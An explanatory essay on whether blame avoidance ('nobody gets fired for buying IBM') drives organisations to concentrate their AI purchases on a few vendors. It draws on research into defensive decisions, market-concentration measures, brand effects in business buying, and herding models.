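# Blame avoidance and the concentration of AI deployment

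## What is defensive procurement, and what would concentration in AI use mean?

Defensive procurement means choosing a supplier because the choice will be easy to defend if it goes badly, while believing that another supplier would serve the organisation better. An old saying in the computer industry describes it as "nobody gets fired for buying IBM." The worry about artificial intelligence (AI) is that thousands of companies, hospitals and government offices will buy it this way, and that most of their AI use will go through a few well-known providers.

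The worry joins four claims into a chain:

1. A buyer picks the AI vendor that is easiest to defend over one that the buyer thinks better.
2. Other organisations copy the choice.
3. The choices add up, until a few vendors serve most of the market.
4. That concentration does harm, for instance because one vendor's breakdown stops work in many organisations at once.

Each link can hold or fail separately. Managers might buy defensively without concentrating AI use, if banks regard one vendor as the safe choice and hospitals regard another as safe. Organisations might copy one another for good reasons, since a neighbour's experience with a product is useful information. A market can also become concentrated without blame avoidance. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, list high fixed costs, economies of scale and network effects among the forces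 that shape the markets supplying AI. And a concentrated market may do little damage if customers can switch vendors quickly.

So evidence for one link is not evidence for the whole chain. No study seems to have measured how far blame avoidance explains organisations' choice of AI vendor, so the case rests on research into the separate links.

### Blame avoidance and the defensive decision

Blame avoidance is acting to reduce the blame one would bear for a bad outcome, rather than to improve the outcome. The term comes from political science. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He attributed this to a "negativity bias" among voters, who react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians who face such voters keep awkward issues off the agenda, blame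 others, leave unpopular decisions to someone else, or switch to the popular position.

At least two of these tactics have obvious counterparts in purchasing. Managers who buy what everyone else has bought are joining the bandwagon, and those who choose a famous vendor can use it as a scapegoat. Weaver also observed that politicians give up discretion even where using it could have won them credit. A manager who lets an approved-supplier list decide makes a similar trade, accepting little credit if the system works in exchange for less blame if it fails.

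In *The Blame Game*, Hood extended the idea of blame avoidance from elected politicians to public bodies at every level. Hood found it in how officials present events, how they divide responsibilities and which routines they follow. Some of this happens in public after a failure. Choosing a vendor is a quieter form, in which officials protect themselves from blame before anything has gone wrong. Hood also argues that blaming is not all bad, because it can help establish who is responsible. That seems right for purchasing too, since a manager who fears being blamed for a bad contract may read it more carefully and get a better outcome.

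The narrower idea of a defensive decision comes from research on management. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, define it as one in which a manager ranks one option as best for the organisation but deliberately chooses a second-best option for self-protection. In their opening example, managers who have already made up their minds hire a consulting firm so that it can take the blame if the plan fails. Defensive procurement is a defensive decision about which supplier to buy from.

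Artinger and colleagues asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had "a defensive component". The average answer was 2.5. Eighty percent of the managers reported at least one such decision, and 17 percent reported at least five. The researchers consider these figures conservative, because people under-report such decisions and because superiors who feared the results may not have passed the survey invitation on to their staff. But the question may also have overcounted defensive decisions, because the definition covers only choices the manager believed were second-best, and a decision can have a defensive component without meeting that condition. The figures also come from a single administration and cover all kinds of decisions, of which buying is a small part.

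The examples managers volunteered are another reason for caution. About 35 percent concerned avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19 percent concerned giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager did describe keeping an outside IT support firm despite its very bad service. But Artinger and colleagues classified this case as lack of motivation, because the manager said the office should have made the effort to look for another firm and had not. Such inertia also keeps big vendors in place, and from outside it looks the same as self-protection.

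A defensive decision is not necessarily a cautious one, because a choice that is safe for the person making it can be reckless for the firm. Artinger and colleagues give the example of investors before the 2008 financial crisis who thought an asset was overvalued but bought it because everyone else was buying.

### Defensive or merely prudent?

Suppose a hospital wants software that drafts medical notes from recorded consultations. It tests products from a dominant vendor, meaning a supplier with so large a market share that choosing it counts as normal, and from a small challenger, meaning a less widely used competitor. The challenger's product makes fewer mistakes in the trial, but the hospital's manager buys from the dominant vendor.

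Buying from the dominant vendor can be prudent or defensive, depending on the manager's reasons, and the invoice is the same either way. If the manager doubts that the challenger will still be in business in two years, finds its security weak, or learns that it has no phone support at night, the dominant vendor may well be the better choice for the hospital overall, and the purchase is prudent. The purchase is defensive if the manager has weighed all of this and still thinks the challenger is better, but signs with the dominant vendor because a failure with an unknown company would be hard to explain to the board.

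Buyers often have good, prudent reasons for choosing a well-known vendor. ISACA's *Buying AI You Are Also Buying Risk*, guidance from a professional association for people who audit and govern information systems, treats procurement as one of an organisation's first lines of defence against AI risk. That work includes evaluating vendors, writing contracts and monitoring use. A buyer can do all of it conscientiously and still choose the best-known vendor. Products also differ in support. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of the parties involved in supplying AI, notes that openly available models may lack long-term support.

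One way to distinguish defensive procurement from prudence is to ask what the manager would have chosen if nobody could ever find out who made the choice. An outage, a leak of patient records or a fine would hurt the hospital just as much, so anonymity would remove only the reasons that protect the manager.

The test is hard to run because researchers cannot see what a buyer believed, and a buyer who acted defensively has every reason to describe the purchase as prudent. Fear of blame will also have led some managers to believe that the well-known product really is better, and their purchases are not defensive on Artinger and colleagues' definition. That strict definition therefore probably misses some of what people worry about. Market share, by contrast, is too broad a measure, because a vendor can win the same share through blame avoidance, quality or inertia.

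### How an organisation buys AI

An organisation can get AI in roughly four ways. It can buy a subscription that gives its staff accounts with a chat assistant. It can pay for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets its own software send requests to a model and receive answers. It can get a model through a cloud company that rents out computing power and also resells models made by others. Or the AI can arrive inside software the organisation already uses, such as an office suite or a patient-records system, in which case the organisation may never have chosen a model.

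Gambacorta and Shreeti divide the supply of AI into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (large general-purpose models that other firms adapt) and applications. An organisation that uses AI at work mostly depends on the developer that made the model, the cloud host whose computers run it and the seller named on the contract. One company may be all three. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, provides models to other firms and operates a chatbot.

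A model's developer, the seller of a service built on it and the customer may be three separate companies, and the customer can then misjudge how concentrated the market is. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes firms that fine-tune a developer's model (train it further on specialised data) and sell the result as an online service. It gives the real-world example of two firms that each fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data. A law practice that switched from one firm to the other would still be using a model from the same developer.

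The distinction between sellers and developers matters for blame because a manager has to defend the choice of the company named on the contract. Suppose the hypothetical hospital chooses a giant software company for defensive reasons. That choice adds to concentration among sellers. Whether it also adds to concentration among developers depends on which developers the software company uses. The software company may well decide that on price and quality, and it can split its requests among several developers or switch developers next year. Defensive buying most affects whichever layer the board, the auditor or the newspaper can see.

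### Concentrated development and concentrated use

Deployment concentration is the degree to which organisations' use of AI goes through a few providers. People often confuse it with concentration in development, which is about how few firms develop AI. The online essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates concentration in the development of AI, in the provision of AI services and in control over what AI systems do. If a handful of developers licensed their models to hundreds of companies, each hosting the models for its own customers, development would be concentrated but services would not. Conversely, dozens of developers might make good models while nearly every organisation reached them through the same cloud company's catalogue.

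A commenter on the essay objected that these dimensions form a chain of dependence rather than being independent, because whoever holds the models or the machines can cut everyone else off. The author replied that a customer who rents a model decides in practice what it does, much as a customer who rents a server from Amazon decides what runs on it, and that a host that lives on its customers' fees cannot easily act against them. But the author conceded that control that looked dispersed could turn out to have been concentrated all along. For an organisation buying AI, the reply describes ordinary use well enough, but the objection applies when the provider withdraws the model or has an outage, since the customer's freedom to choose tasks is then worth very little.

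### Measuring concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market of many small firms scores close to zero, and a market with a single firm scores 100², or 10,000. If three AI vendors have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If nervous buyers then move ten percentage points of the market from the smallest vendor to the largest, the shares become 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the index rises to 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so the leader's ten extra points add 1,100 to the index, while the smallest vendor's loss subtracts only 300.

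The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines it shares with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), defines a "highly concentrated" market as one with a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) above 1,800. A market of five equal firms is above that threshold, at 2,000, and a market of six equal firms is just below it, at 1,667. A market of three firms scores at least 3,333. The agencies raised their thresholds in 2010 but later returned to the older, stricter figure. The FTC confirmed in February 2025 that the guidelines remained in force, and Brown (2026) reported in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* that the agency was applying them to mergers of AI companies.

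But the threshold is a screen for mergers. When a merger adds more than 100 points in a market above the threshold, the agencies presume that it harms competition unless the companies show otherwise. In the invented market, the nervous buyers added 800 points without any merger, so this rule would not apply.

An HHI also depends on the layer it measures. Suppose ten law practices of equal size each buy from a different seller, all ten sellers build on one developer's model, and two cloud companies host five sellers each. For the same ten purchases, the index is 1,000 for sellers, 5,000 for hosts and 10,000 for developers. Real markets show similar gaps. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, gives an index of only about 490 for the organisations that produced frontier models in 2025, while three companies hold 63 percent of cloud infrastructure. Even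 if those three were equal in size, they alone would add more than 1,300 points to a cloud index. The 490 figure describes who makes advanced models, which is a poor guide to whose models organisations use.

The most important layer to watch depends on the harm. Hosts matter most for the risk that many organisations lose service at the same time, while developers matter most for the risk that those organisations all make the same mistake, even if they buy from many different sellers.

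## When does a manager gain by picking the vendor that is easiest to defend?

A manager can gain from buying a product that is worse for the organisation, because the organisation gets most of the benefit of a good purchase while the manager takes much of the blame for a bad one. How often this happens depends on a few quantities, and a simple model shows which matter most.

### A model of the choice

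Suppose a manager believes that a challenger would be worth G more to the organisation than the dominant vendor. G is a net figure, so it already counts what failures would cost the organisation. The manager receives only a share of it, a, in the form of a bonus, a promotion or a good name. If the purchase fails, which happens with probability p, the manager bears blame b, measured in the same units as the gain. The manager picks the dominant vendor when

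a × G < p(challenger) × b(challenger) − p(dominant) × b(dominant)

The left side is what the manager personally gives up by passing over the challenger, and the right side is the extra blame the manager can expect from choosing the challenger.

If a = 0.05 and G = 10, the manager's share of the gain is 0.5. The challenger fails 8 percent of the time and each failure brings blame of 10, so the expected blame is 0.8. The dominant vendor fails 10 percent of the time, but each failure brings blame of only 2, so the expected blame is 0.2. Choosing the challenger therefore adds 0.6 in expected blame, which is more than the manager's 0.5 share of the gain, so the manager picks the dominant vendor even though it is worse and more likely to fail. This choice leaves the manager 0.1 better off, but the organisation loses the gain of 10.

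Small changes can reverse the manager's choice. For each quantity, the table shows the value at which the manager switches to the challenger if the others stay the same.

| Quantity | In the example | The manager picks the challenger if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's share of the gain | 0.05 | above 0.06 |
| Organisation's gain | 10 | above 12 |
| Challenger's failure rate | 8% | below 7% |
| Dominant vendor's failure rate | 10% | above 15% |
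| Blame if the challenger fails | 10 | below 8.75 |
| Blame if the dominant vendor fails | 2 | above 3 |

The two failure rates have very different effects. The challenger wins the contract by improving its failure rate by a little over one percentage point, whereas the dominant vendor can get worse by five points before it loses the contract. (In practice a worse failure rate would also raise G, so the dominant vendor has somewhat less room than this.)

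The gap between the two amounts of blame matters more than their size. If both failures brought the same blame, the manager in the example would pick the challenger however harsh the blame was, because the challenger fails less often. When the amounts differ, raising both in proportion widens the gap. Doubling them, to 20 and 4, doubles the extra expected blame for picking the challenger to 1.2. Cutting the original amounts by a fifth lowers it to 0.48, and the manager switches to the challenger.

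The numbers are invented, but it seems realistic that a manager would get a small share of the gain and a large share of the blame. B2B Marketing Directions (2026), a blog about selling to businesses, argues that most buyers expect little reward if something they recommend works, and serious damage to their careers if it doesn't.

### Why a well-known vendor's failure brings less blame

People tend to feel more responsible for a bad outcome if they departed from the normal choice, because they can easily imagine having made it. Simonson (1992), in *The Influence of Anticipating Regret and Responsibility on Purchase Decisions*, tested whether this applies to brands. In one experiment, 122 marketing students imagined that a friend had bought a CD player for them. The friend had either chosen a cheap, lesser-known player that proved less reliable or paid more for a well-known one that proved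 no better. Eighty-two percent said the first choice would upset them more. Much like a manager, the friend is spending someone else's money and is responsible for the result. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because one friend bought an inferior player and the other only overpaid.

In a larger experiment, Simonson asked 218 students which product they would choose for themselves from pairs with identical features, such as a Panasonic video recorder at $299 and a SounDesign one at $209, with no information about reliability. A control group chose the well-known brand 50 percent of the time. A second group, who first considered how they would feel if each choice turned out to be wrong, chose it 67 percent of the time.

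This is good evidence that thinking about mistakes pushes people towards famous brands, but it is weaker evidence about blame. Simonson told another group that the researchers would rate how effective they were as consumers, which is much closer to a manager's situation. That group chose the well-known brand 55 percent of the time, and the difference from the control group was too small to rule out chance. In 58 percent of their answers, people in the group expected the researchers to think it a bigger mistake to pay extra for a famous brand that proved no better. So the defensible choice depends on who is judging, and a manager who answers to a cost-cutting finance director may find the cheaper challenger easier to defend.

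The students also had no reason to think the lesser-known brand was better, so choosing Panasonic was not a defensive decision in the strict sense. They did not spend any money either. *Remedying Hyperopia*, a later study of regret and real purchases, makes the same criticism of earlier consumer research, including Simonson's. Researchers disagree even about the direction of the effect. *The Effect of Anticipating Regret and Satisfaction on Consumer Preference* (Kim, 2023) proposes that anticipating regret moves people away from the default option.

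Blame can also depend on what an employer can infer about a manager's ability, rather than on feelings. *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (Zwiebel, 1995) models employers who cannot observe managers' ability directly and judge them by comparing their results with other managers' results. If everyone uses the standard method and does badly, an employer can see that the manager was unlucky. The employer cannot make that comparison for a manager who tried something new. In this model, most managers may turn down an innovation even when it offers a better range of outcomes than the industry standard.

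In another version of the model, *Corporate Conservatism Herd Behavior Relative Compensation*, very able and very weak managers are more likely than average ones to adopt a better innovation, presumably because the able are unlikely to be dismissed and the weak have less to lose from an unclear evaluation. When the expected improvement is small, most managers who could innovate stay with the standard, which matches the role of G above. Defensive procurement should therefore be most common where AI products are close in quality, which is also where each such purchase does the organisation the least harm.

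Sticking with the standard vendor can also be sensible. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, points out that estimates of an innovation's value contain random error. If a typical untested alternative is worse than what a firm already has, one that looks slightly better in a trial probably did so by chance. A profit-maximising firm should then reject any alternative that does not look substantially better, and a more successful firm should be pickier still. A manager who passes over a promising AI start-up may be following this reasoning rather than avoiding blame.

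### What managers report about themselves

Artinger and colleagues surveyed German public managers and found that defensive decisions were common at all six levels of management. The survey also gives some evidence about when blame matters. The managers rated eight statements about their team's approach to failure, including that the team's first response to an error is to look for the person responsible, and that anyone who makes a mistake would do well to hide it.

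Managers in teams that dealt with failure more constructively reported fewer defensive decisions. The correlation was −0.31, so the two measures share about a tenth of their variation. Managers who spoke up more to their own superiors also reported fewer defensive decisions, but the correlation was weaker, at −0.15. Both results held after the researchers controlled for rank, age, experience, job satisfaction and some other factors. In the model, a team that looks for someone to blame raises b.

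The cause could also run the other way, since people who have made decisions they are not proud of may excuse them by describing their team as quick to blame. Artinger and colleagues say that settling the question would require an experiment. Their data contain a hint that managers do make such excuses. Fourteen percent of the reasons managers gave for defensive decisions involved politics, yet managers whose work was directly influenced by local politicians reported no more defensive decisions than the rest. The researchers suggest that managers may have used politics as a scapegoat.

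*Play it safe!* (2019), the Max Planck Society's press release for the study, mentions preliminary findings that defensive decisions are even more widespread in private companies, but gives no figures. It also notes that two of the three researchers co-founded Simply Rational, a spin-off of their institute, so they may have a commercial interest in the subject.

*Defensive decision making* (Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues, 2021) presents a ten-statement questionnaire meant to improve on counting remembered decisions. Five statements measure "avoidance", such as "I like to leave risky decisions to others." The other five measure "approach", the willingness to decide in spite of risk, including risk to oneself. The researchers developed the scale with 145 people from a German online work platform and checked it with 170 members of a business network.

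They then surveyed 187 people in the United Kingdom twice, six weeks apart. People who said in the first survey that their team was a safe place to take personal risks scored lower on avoidance in the second, with a correlation of −0.20. Those who feared losing their jobs scored higher, with a correlation of 0.20. Both correlations are weak, but their directions are what one would expect if failure harms insecure employees more. The researchers' own explanation is that people protect whatever resources they have left, such as a job or self-confidence, when those are threatened.

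A more basic problem with using the scale to study procurement is that it measures reluctance to make decisions, and defensive procurement usually involves making one. None of the scale's ten statements is about choosing an option the respondent believed was second-best. Someone who always checks with management before deciding scores high on avoidance, but may be doing just what the job requires. A manager who confidently signs a large contract with the dominant vendor, knowing that the challenger is better, might score low.

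Both studies rely on self-reports, and Marx-Fleck and colleagues point out that people who choose defensively may later persuade themselves that the rejected option would not have been good for the organisation.

### Brands in industrial and software buying

Research on industrial buyers is more relevant because they buy for organisations. *A study of brand equity in an organizational‐buying context* (Hutton, 1997) found that these buyers would pay a significant premium for their favourite brand, and were more likely to do so the better known the brand was. The purchases were again hypothetical.

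*When do B2B brands influence the decision making of organizational buyers?* (Brown, Zablah and colleagues, 2011) found that brands influenced buyers most when risk was low or high, and least in between. It reported a scenario study of 206 members of buying groups and a survey of 180. The result partly supports two opposing expectations. Brands might matter less as the stakes rise, because buyers examine the product more carefully, or they might matter more, because a trusted name is reassuring when much could go wrong. The pattern was stronger where suppliers faced little competition.

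Applied to AI, this would mean that a well-known name matters most when an organisation is buying either a few cheap chat subscriptions or a system that a whole hospital will depend on. An earlier dissertation, *Determinants of Brand Sensitivity in Organizational Buying Contexts* (Brown, 2007), found that the intangibility of a product is the main factor that makes organisations rely on brands. Software is among the most intangible products, which is another reason to expect strong brand effects in AI.

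However, a buyer may rely on a brand for reasons other than avoiding blame, such as reducing the organisation's risk, which is prudent, or saving time. Forrester's *Is Branding a Smart Investment for Your Organization?* describes business buyers who have more information than they can process and use brands as a shortcut. These studies show that well-known suppliers have an advantage with professional buyers, but not how much of it comes from fear of blame.

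PPC Land's *The B2B buying formula LinkedIn says AI just scrambled* reports on a survey of 750 business buyers by LinkedIn and the consultancy Bain & Company. Being able to defend the decision if it went wrong ranked first among five emotional needs, and confidence that the product would do the job ranked second. If a purchase had gone wrong, the buyers considered "companies like us recommended them" 1.5 times more defensible than saying the vendor was the market leader, and 10 times more defensible than saying the vendor was little known but much cheaper.

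By those ratios, "market leader" is nearly seven times as defensible as "little known but cheaper". That makes the five-to-one gap in blame in the worked example more plausible, although the survey rated excuses and did not measure the blame anyone received. The survey also gives reason to doubt that defensive buyers all choose the biggest vendor. A recommendation from similar companies was a better excuse than market leadership, and a small challenger that is popular among hospitals could offer it to a hospital manager. Being a category leader also had no notable influence on the researchers' overall score of buyers' confidence.

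LinkedIn sells advertising to companies that want to reach such buyers, and some of its claims go beyond the data. In *Introducing Buyability*, a LinkedIn and Bain presentation, Turner, Schwarz and Cleghorn (2026) say that a vendor is over 20 times more likely to win if everyone in the buying group knows it from the start, based on a comparison of 81 percent with 4 percent. These appear to be shares of completed purchases. If so, they do not measure a vendor's chances of winning, because well-known vendors are probably considered for far more contracts.

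Another survey found less concern with choosing a safe vendor. According to CustomerThink's *Thought Leadership or Brand*, "hidden buyers" rated five other considerations as more important than whether a vendor was the "safest choice". Hidden buyers are staff in departments such as legal, finance and procurement who influence a purchase but aren't the product's main users. Their ratings fit poorly with the LinkedIn and Bain account, in which hidden buyers are the most cautious people in the buying group. According to Brand Finance, a brand consultancy, the LinkedIn and Bain research found that hidden buyers were 70 percent more likely than the product's direct buyers to reject an unfamiliar brand.

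The model has only one manager, which is a weakness because hidden buyers also influence the decision. Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying* puts the average purchase at 13 people inside the organisation and nine outside it. A group can spread blame so thinly that nobody has much to fear, but it can also give more people a chance to object, and some of them have little to gain. A lawyer who approves an AI contract will get almost no credit if the product saves nurses an hour a day, so for that lawyer *a* is close to zero and only the expected blame counts. Suppose each of 13 people has a 10 percent chance of objecting to the challenger, independently of the others, and a single objection is enough to block it. The challenger is then approved only about a quarter of the time. If each person's chance of objecting to the dominant vendor is 2 percent, that vendor is approved about three-quarters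 of the time. Real groups discuss and compromise, so the effect is smaller in practice, but a committee can still be more defensive than any of its members.

A nervous group of buyers can also decide not to buy. According to a LinkedIn figure reported by PPC Land, buyers abandon 40 percent of deals because they cannot get past their fear of making a mistake. Where that happens with AI, blame avoidance slows adoption without giving the dominant vendor any new business.

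The evidence on software is thin and mostly commercial. Bain & Company's *Raising the Odds on a Deal* draws on a survey of recent buyers of either staff-management software or cloud platforms for storing and analysing data. NewtonX, which ran the survey, says that it asked 750 buyers about actual purchases and that "being a safe internal choice" was one of five themes that shaped those purchases. Actual purchases are better evidence than students' choices about hypothetical video recorders, but Bain was developing a measure to sell to vendors, and buyers who felt safe may also have chosen the best product. None of the studies above examined purchases of AI, or compared a buyer's private ranking of vendors with the vendor the buyer then chose.

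### Does blame make buyers more careful?

If fear of blame makes managers check vendors and contracts more carefully, an organisation might accept a few defensive purchases to prevent many careless ones.

The model supports part of this argument, because blame can lead a manager to make a more careful and better purchase. Suppose a careful trial before signing would cut either vendor's failure rate by two percentage points and take the manager effort worth 0.05. With the challenger, the trial lowers the manager's expected blame by 0.2, so it is worth the effort. It also brings the challenger's failure rate down to 6 percent, low enough for the manager to choose it.

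With the dominant vendor, the same trial lowers the manager's expected blame by only 0.04, so the manager will not run it. Blame encourages managers to check a vendor when they expect a lot of it, and they expect little with the dominant vendor. The supplier the organisation is most likely to choose therefore gets the least scrutiny. Halving both amounts of blame would lead the manager to pick the challenger but would also halve the reward for checking it, so reducing blame across the board is only a partial solution. Making the two amounts more equal would do better on both the choice of vendor and the incentive to check it.

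A manager would gain less by picking the vendor that is easiest to defend if employers judged how the manager chose more than how the purchase turned out. Artinger and colleagues recommend this because a manager controls the process but not the outcome. Marx-Fleck and colleagues, citing earlier research, say that people who answer for outcomes tend to stick with previous decisions to avoid criticism, even when they know better. A manager who answered for the process would be blamed for skipping the security review, whichever vendor won, but not for an outage that nobody could have foreseen. This only works if the process is neutral. If it awards points for a vendor's size or years in business, the dominant vendor becomes the easiest to defend again.

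## Why do organisations copy one another's choice of supplier?

A purchase is easier to defend if similar organisations have made the same one. That gives managers a reason to copy, but they may have others. A parent organisation may have told them to, they may think other organisations know something they don't, or they may have taken the same courses as other managers and learned the same idea of a sensible purchase. Copying is blame avoidance only when managers do it to protect a reputation, so a sector's use of a single AI vendor is not in itself evidence that anyone feared blame.

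### Three pressures to be alike

The best-known account of why organisations copy one another comes from sociology. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organisations in the same field are so similar. Max Weber thought competition was the main reason firms became rational and bureaucratic. DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had since replaced competition as the main force, and that organisations were becoming more alike without necessarily becoming more efficient. They called this institutional isomorphism and described three pressures that cause it.

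Coercive pressure comes from bodies that an organisation depends on, such as a government, a parent company or a large customer. If a hospital group tells all its hospitals to use one AI assistant, a manager who complies may have no opinion about the vendor. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. An organisation that can't tell what will work imitates one that seems successful. A regional bank that can't predict which assistant will help its staff may buy the one a bigger bank announced last month. Normative pressure comes from the professions. Chief information officers who hold the same certificates, attend the same conferences and move between employers may draw up the same shortlist of AI vendors wherever they work.

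These pressures matter more in some settings than in others. According to Powell's (2023) lecture slides on the theory, organisations in the same niche become similar anyway where competition is fierce and weak performers go under. Elsewhere, they may still converge if they belong to a well-structured field and also share a regulator, work where success is ambiguous or unpredictable, or are subject to professional projects or certification.

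Public hospitals seem especially likely to copy one another's AI, because they compete little, answer to the same authorities, employ licensed professionals, and would struggle to tell whether software that drafts medical notes has improved care. Small software firms that lose customers within months of picking a poor model are less likely to do so. If they all used the same model, the likelier reason would be that firms with worse ones had lost out. Banks face both strong competition and strong pressure to conform. *Strategic Response to Institutional Influences on Information Systems Outsourcing*, a study of 226 commercial banks, examined when they give in to that pressure and when they resist it.

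The theory is about practices and structures, so it doesn't necessarily predict that organisations will pick the same vendor. Every hospital in a region could appoint an AI committee, write an AI policy and buy note-drafting software because the others had, but still buy from ten different companies. Powell raises a related problem that a reviewer might find with the article today. Once a practice is established in one department, it can stop the wider organisation from settling on another, so pressure to conform can produce unintended variety. If a hospital's radiologists and accountants each use the tool that others in their profession use, the hospital may end up with two vendors.

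DiMaggio and Powell's categories also don't separate blame avoidance from other motives. A bank that imitates a bigger bank may be trying to learn from it or to share the blame if things go wrong, and both count as mimetic. Economists have modelled the two motives separately.

### Copying in order to learn

In 1992 Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed how sensible people who learn from one another can end up ignoring their own information. Economists call this an information cascade.

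Suppose hospitals choose one after another between two products, A and B. Before any trials, each product is equally likely to be the better one. Each hospital runs a private trial that identifies the better product 70 percent of the time. It can see what earlier hospitals bought, but not their trial results.

1. The first hospital's trial favours A, so it buys A.
2. The second hospital's trial also favours A, so it buys A too. (If its trial had favoured B, the evidence would have been level. Assume that a hospital follows its own trial in that case.)
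3. The third hospital's trial favours B. But the hospital can work out that the first two trials favoured A, which leaves a 70 percent chance that A is better, so it buys A.
4. The fourth hospital learns nothing from the third one's purchase, because the third would have bought A whatever its own trial showed. It is in the same position as the third and buys A, as does every hospital after it.

A hundred hospitals may then be using A on the basis of two trials. The first two trials both favour the worse product with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, and both favour the better one with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. If they disagree, the results cancel out and the process starts again with the next hospital. The probability that the whole sector ends up copying the wrong choice is therefore 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16 percent.

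Copying still makes sense for the later hospitals, since their own trials would mislead them 30 percent of the time. But it leaves most of the sector's information unused. If all hundred hospitals had published their trial results, the chance of a majority favouring the worse product would have been less than one in 10,000.

A cascade is also easy to break, because so little evidence supports it. If a single published trial favoured B, the next hospital whose own trial also favoured B would buy it, even if ninety hospitals had already bought A.

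### Copying in order to protect a reputation

Nobody in the hospital example fears blame, but the managers modelled in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) care how a choice will make them look. They may ignore good information of their own and imitate other managers, which is rational for them but inefficient for society.

In the model, two managers decide one after the other. Each is either able or weak, and neither knows which they are. An able manager gets information that helps identify the better choice, while a weak one gets only noise. Employers use both managers' choices and the results to judge how likely each is to be able.

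Suppose half of all managers are able. An able manager's trial picks the better of two vendors 90 percent of the time, and a weak manager's trial does so 50 percent of the time. Before any trial, each vendor is equally likely to be the better one. The first manager buys from the vendor that the first trial favoured. The table shows the probability that employers would then assign to the second manager being able, if they assumed that this manager also bought according to his or her own trial.

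| Second manager's choice | If able managers err independently | If able managers all see the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right, same as the first manager's | 64% | 66% |
| Right, different from the first manager's | 64% | 60% |
| Wrong, same as the first manager's | 17% | 33% |
| Wrong, different from the first manager's | 17% | 7% |

If competent managers all see the same evidence, two managers who disagree cannot both be competent, but two who make the same mistake may be, because the evidence could have been misleading. An employer therefore puts the chance that a manager is competent at 33 percent if the manager was wrong along with someone else, and at only 7 percent if the manager was wrong alone.

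Now suppose the second manager's trial contradicts the first purchase. With one trial favouring each vendor, the two are equally likely to prove better. If the second manager chooses the other vendor, their reputation will average about 33 percent (halfway between 60 and 7). If they copy the first manager, it will average about 50 percent (halfway between 66 and 33), so they copy. Employers who realise this will stop treating a copied purchase as evidence about the manager, but that only returns the manager to the 50 percent they started with.

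If able managers err independently, the average is about 40 percent whichever vendor the second manager picks, so that manager no longer has this reason to copy the first. Scharfstein and Stein therefore concluded that their result holds only if able managers' errors are correlated.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this holds only in a special case. In the example, the manager is indifferent only because the vendors started out equal. Suppose instead that vendor A starts with a 60 percent chance of being better, perhaps because of its record with other products. The first manager buys A, and the second manager's trial favours B. The two trials cancel out, so A is still 60 percent likely to be better. A manager who wants to look right will buy A, even though a shared mistake is no more forgivable than a solitary one.

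Copying does no harm here if A is also the better bet for the organisation. But suppose that if A proves better, it is better by 1 unit, while if B does, it is better by 3. On average, B is worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units more. The manager still buys A, because employers in the model consider whether a manager was right, not by how much. This is a defensive decision in the strict sense, since the manager knows that B is the better bet. A real manager might face the same choice between an established AI vendor and a challenger that will probably disappoint but could be far better.

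Zwiebel's model of corporate conservatism has a similar logic, since following the standard method there makes bad luck easier to recognise.

Learning and reputational herding can lead to the same purchases, and organisations may also buy the same product without copying one another. Devenow and Welch (1996) note that investors may all buy the same "hot" stocks because they have received the same information. Hospitals might likewise all buy a product because they read the same favourable study of it.

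An experiment could separate learning from blame-sharing as motives for copying by varying what the board knows. Suppose a manager is told in confidence that another hospital has bought from vendor A. A manager who is trying to learn should copy as often as if the news were public, because it is just as informative. But a manager who wants to share the blame for a mistake gains nothing by copying, because the board does not know that another hospital made the same choice.

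### Experiments on imitation

Tingling and Parent (2002), in *Mimetic Isomorphism and Technology Evaluation*, tested whether technology buyers would copy a choice that their own staff had rated worse. They used a Canadian magazine's mailing list to recruit 348 managers, most of them senior, who had a role in buying technology. Each manager read a scenario in which their organisation had evaluated two new, incompatible products and scored one 161 out of 225 and the other 156. In some versions, the manager had also heard at a trade show that a competitor had picked the lower-scoring product.

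Only 9 percent of managers picked the lower-scoring product without this news, compared with 27 percent of those who received it. The figure was 37 percent when the text described the competitor as "high performing", though this further increase could be due to chance. When the text stressed that the competitor had rejected the higher-scoring product, 25 percent picked the lower-scoring one.

An unverified remark at a trade show tripled the share of managers who went against their own staff, but this is weak evidence of blame avoidance. Tingling and Parent kept the gap between the scores within the evaluation's margin of error, so a competitor's choice could reasonably decide the matter. They also implied that only one product would survive, as VHS had beaten Betamax in home video. They acknowledge that managers may have backed the product they expected others to choose, to avoid being stuck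 with the losing standard. The managers also had no board to answer to, and only about a tenth of those invited took part.

Bellé, Belardinelli and colleagues (2018), in *On Iron Cages and Suboptimal Choices*, tested all three of DiMaggio and Powell's pressures in eight randomised experiments with 764 Italian public employees. Participants chose between two systems. A control group saw only how the systems performed. The others also read that a higher authority, their best-performing peers or their professional network preferred one of the systems. All three pressures drew people towards the preferred system when both performed equally well. People tended to give in to the pressure even when they read that the preferred system was worse.

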